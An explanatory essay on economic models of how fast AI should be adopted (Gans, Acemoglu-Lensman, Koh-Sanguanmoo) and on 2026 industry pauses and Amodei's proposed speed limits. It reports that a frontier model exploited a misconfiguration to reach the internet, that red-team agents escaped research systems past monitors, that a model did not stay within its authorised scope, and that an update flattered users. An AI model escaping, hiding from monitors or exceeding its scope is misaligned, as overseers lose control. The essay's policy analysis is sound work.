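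Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because faster improvement also makes a disaster worse and a few years' delay matters little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. But the 60-year figure depends heavily on their discount rate of 4 percent, which is barely above the 3.8 percent growth rate. At that discount rate, the present value of losses that grow at 3.8 percent a year is 500 times the first year's loss, compared with about 71 times for losses that grow at 2.6 percent. Waiting also sacrifices little output at first, because the example starts with two equally productive technologies.

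Private firms switch too early in this model because they count only the damage that falls on them. A social media company might profit from AI-written disinformation that harms everyone else. Firms may also switch in the wrong order, with the most dangerous sectors first. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage it imposes on others would solve both problems, but the government would need to know a lot about each sector. A single tax on all sectors can't change the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman also consider banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

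The argument for delay depends on their assumption that a danger comes to light equally fast no matter how few people use the technology. They assume this for simplicity and point out that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But thalidomide's effects came to light during the American delay only because women abroad were taking the drug.

### When use reveals the danger

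*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), a draft of Gans's 2025 article in *Economic Policy*, makes the opposite assumption. In its two-period model, the chance of discovering a danger in the first period equals the share of potential use that takes place, so nobody learns anything if nobody uses the technology.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a technology at full use brings benefits of 10 a year. There is a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case full use also does 40 of damage a year. People can use it for two years. If they discover a danger in the first year, they stop in the second if they can. If they discover none, they use it fully in the second. The table gives the expected benefit minus damage over both years.

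| How a danger comes to light | Can people stop? | No use in year 1 | Half use in year 1 | Full use in year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through use | Yes | 2 | 6 | **10** |
| Through use | No | 2 | **4.5** | 4 |
| Through a year of research | Yes | 8 | 9 | **10** |
| Through a year of research | No | **8** | 6 | 4 |

If people adopt the technology fully and cannot stop using it, the first year has an expected value of 2, which is the benefit of 10 minus a 20 percent chance of losing 40. The second year also has an expected value of 2, from an 80 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 20 percent chance of being stuck with a net loss of 30. The total is 4, however people discover the danger.

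Waiting is best only in the bottom row, which matches Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions. If people learn through use and can stop, full use is much better than waiting, because they learn nothing in a year without use. If they learn through use but can't stop, a limited trial is best.

Gans shows that fast adoption can make sense even when a regulator expects the technology to do more harm than good. Suppose the chance of danger is 30 percent, so that full use loses 2 a year on average. A year of full use is still worthwhile if people can stop afterwards. They then have a 70 percent chance of gaining 10 in the second year, which is worth 7 on average and brings the expected total to 5. If they can't stop, no trial of any size is worth running.

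His case for speed works only if the danger appears quickly and the damage ends when people stop using the technology. In his example, a year of full use always reveals the danger, but asbestos or X-rays could easily have passed such a test. Damage to the ozone layer also continued after people stopped using CFCs.

Gans accepts that testing before release suits products such as drugs, but thinks it is less useful when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour. A test might show that a chatbot makes it easier for students to cheat, but not whether they end up learning less. In a commentary for Project Syndicate, Gans (2024) recommends making adoption easier to reverse. A hospital, for example, could keep its staff in practice at reading scans without AI.

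### A limit that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both learning by use and learning by waiting. In their model, the regulator doesn't know how much the firm has learned privately, or exactly how far the firm's interests differ from society's. They recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, which caps how far the firm can scale up the technology in each period.

The regulator works out how widely it would deploy the technology itself, given the current evidence, and caps the firm's deployment at that level. In the next period it reviews the evidence and sets a new cap. It might allow a million users this year and, if monitoring finds nothing wrong, three million next year. The firm can stay below the cap without paying a penalty.

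Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better result in the worst case. They assume that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is keener on the technology than society, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. If such a firm holds back voluntarily, it has probably seen bad news or expects to learn something important, and society would want it to hold back too. Otherwise it goes up to the cap, which is as far as the regulator would have gone. The guarantee may not hold for a firm that is more cautious than society.

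They also prove that if the technology grows in discrete steps, a regulator would keep to no other rule with the same guarantee. A regulator that announces a five-year ban will be tempted to lift it if reassuring evidence arrives after two years, and firms may plan on that. A cap that already responds to evidence doesn't create this temptation.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model assumes that the technology can never be scaled back, which makes caution more valuable. That assumption suits open-weight models better than a chatbot that its developer can withdraw overnight. They are also not sure that AI needs a limit yet. In June 2026, a month before the intrusion at Hugging Face, they wrote that a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looked premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a lot.

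### Rivals, measurement and development

All three models describe a single society, so they don't cover the case where one country slows down and another does not. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. If American companies delayed their releases, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects release delays to preserve the American lead, but expects limits on computing power or automated research to shrink it. These figures are rough because nobody can observe how Chinese developers would do without American models.

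A speed limit also needs a measure of speed, and AI has no standard one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower scores are better, and developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), OpenAI scored GPT-4 at about 0.91 and its latest models below 0.8. Standard perplexity can't fall below 1, so OpenAI must be using a different scale, perhaps a logarithmic one.

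Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not directly track performance on the tasks people care about, and that better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. A developer could therefore obey the limit while its models became more dangerous. Pachocki has not proposed a first threshold.

Gans, like Acemoglu and Lensman, counts only harm from adopted technology, which leaves out harm during development, such as the Hugging Face intrusion. Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap could cover development as well as deployment, but to enforce it, a regulator would have to know what a company was doing internally. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't specify who would monitor that or how.

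### Pauses and restrictions in 2026

AI companies tried several kinds of delay in 2026, all of them voluntary. OpenAI, for example, restricted one dangerous capability instead of holding back a whole model. On 1 September it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and said only a small group of testers would have the model's full cyber capabilities. The version on general release refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access gradually.

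This kind of staged access resembles the limited trial in the two-year example, and it has the same weakness as a small drug trial. Trusted testers can find out what the model can do, but not how criminals would use it. Staged access can also keep useful tools from defenders, as Hugging Face found in July.

OpenAI also paused training twice. In August it began a two-week pause in part of its *reinforcement learning*, the score-based training behind the flattering GPT-4o update. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company moved resources to safety work. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one exploited a misconfiguration to reach the internet.

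The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, OpenAI now bars internet access while it trains these models, and METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, have since reported several more vulnerabilities in its systems.

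This pause had a clear purpose, and OpenAI learned a lot by testing instead of just waiting. But OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which is a lower standard than finding no route at all.

In late September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release slows deployment, but a company can still use the model internally or build the next one.

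Anthropic's first pauses, in August, were partial. It halted outside tests of its models' cyber capabilities and stopped its riskier training exercises for several weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company went further in November, postponing the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and pausing the general release of new frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had prompted the training delay and that it had let staff move to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

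The table covers the main measures. Where a company has not named a test for ending a measure, the last column gives the evidence that the company's stated reasons imply.

| Measure | What it slows | Position in early December 2026 | Evidence that would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on Astra's cyber capabilities | Use | OpenAI planned to widen access | Little misuse, and safeguards that withstand attack |
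| OpenAI's September pause | Development | Ended on 1 October | Agents cannot easily escape unnoticed |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deployment | OpenAI dropped the October release | The model reliably stays within its instructions |
| Anthropic's training delay | Development | Lasts until at least January | Enough progress on safety and security |
| Anthropic's release pause | Deployment | In force | Better detection of misuse |
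| Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps with AI research | Development | Announced on 30 November | None, because it ends by date |

### Amodei's speed limit

By late July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Pachocki, had signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories argue that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. The statement does not ask for an immediate slowdown.

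In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He proposed tying the pace to safety. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes the scheme: once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer could not advance or sell it without evidence that it met particular safety requirements.

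In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out what a law should contain. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists five principles:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block unacceptable ones.
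- Outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
- A much more capable model could not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could stop the training or deployment of models that passed set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exception for safety work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate and imagines AI reaching a dangerous level after six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add a more serious 12 to 18 months, but relying on that still assumes people can solve the safety problems in that time.

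A fixed wait also differs from Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit because it ends on schedule, regardless of what people have found. Two weeks of intensive study may reveal that a model often ignores instructions, but not that it misbehaves rarely or only in long projects. Amodei's extendable wait and capability thresholds are closer to a limit that responds to evidence. But he has not said where the thresholds should be, so a regulator would still face the problem of measurement.

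### Costs, power and enforcement

Delay can deprive people of benefits, as it does with medicines. Amodei himself expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, people could die because of even a short delay. But pausing work on new models for a few weeks would do much less harm than withdrawing AI from hospitals or stopping development indefinitely, because people could still use existing models.

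Critics also worry about who would control the pace. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei discusses how to make AI behave well but not how to make regulators do so. He also thinks large companies would use their lawyers to shape the rules and keep competitors out. Amodei wants the law to apply only to frontier developers, which would spare most small companies, though a new competitor would come under the same rules once it caught up with those developers.

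Delaying deployment without delaying development could concentrate power in another way, because employees of an AI company could use a model for months before anyone else had anything as capable. Amodei's principles reduce this risk by covering internal use, and Anthropic has postponed full internal deployment of one model.

Voluntary limits are hard to enforce. Other companies' caution did not stop Google from releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Outside evaluators can check what a company does, but their access is limited. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's offer to give evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these fall short of that promise.

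One of the four, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish findings based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo can report the refusal.

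Legal requirements could have loopholes too. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that a law could stop companies from gaming them. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework to comply with a California law and another for its own use.

A national speed limit on AI would also need the support of a federal government that has refused to slow it down. In late September President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Days later he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits, but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to set stricter rules, which would let them act without waiting for the federal government to change its position.

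A common reason for refusing to slow down is the fear of falling behind China, which Amodei partly shares. He thinks a complete halt would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If every new American model were delayed by 90 days and Chinese development did not slow, a lead of six or seven months would disappear after two or three models. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that the lead would shrink more slowly, because Chinese developers would have less to copy.
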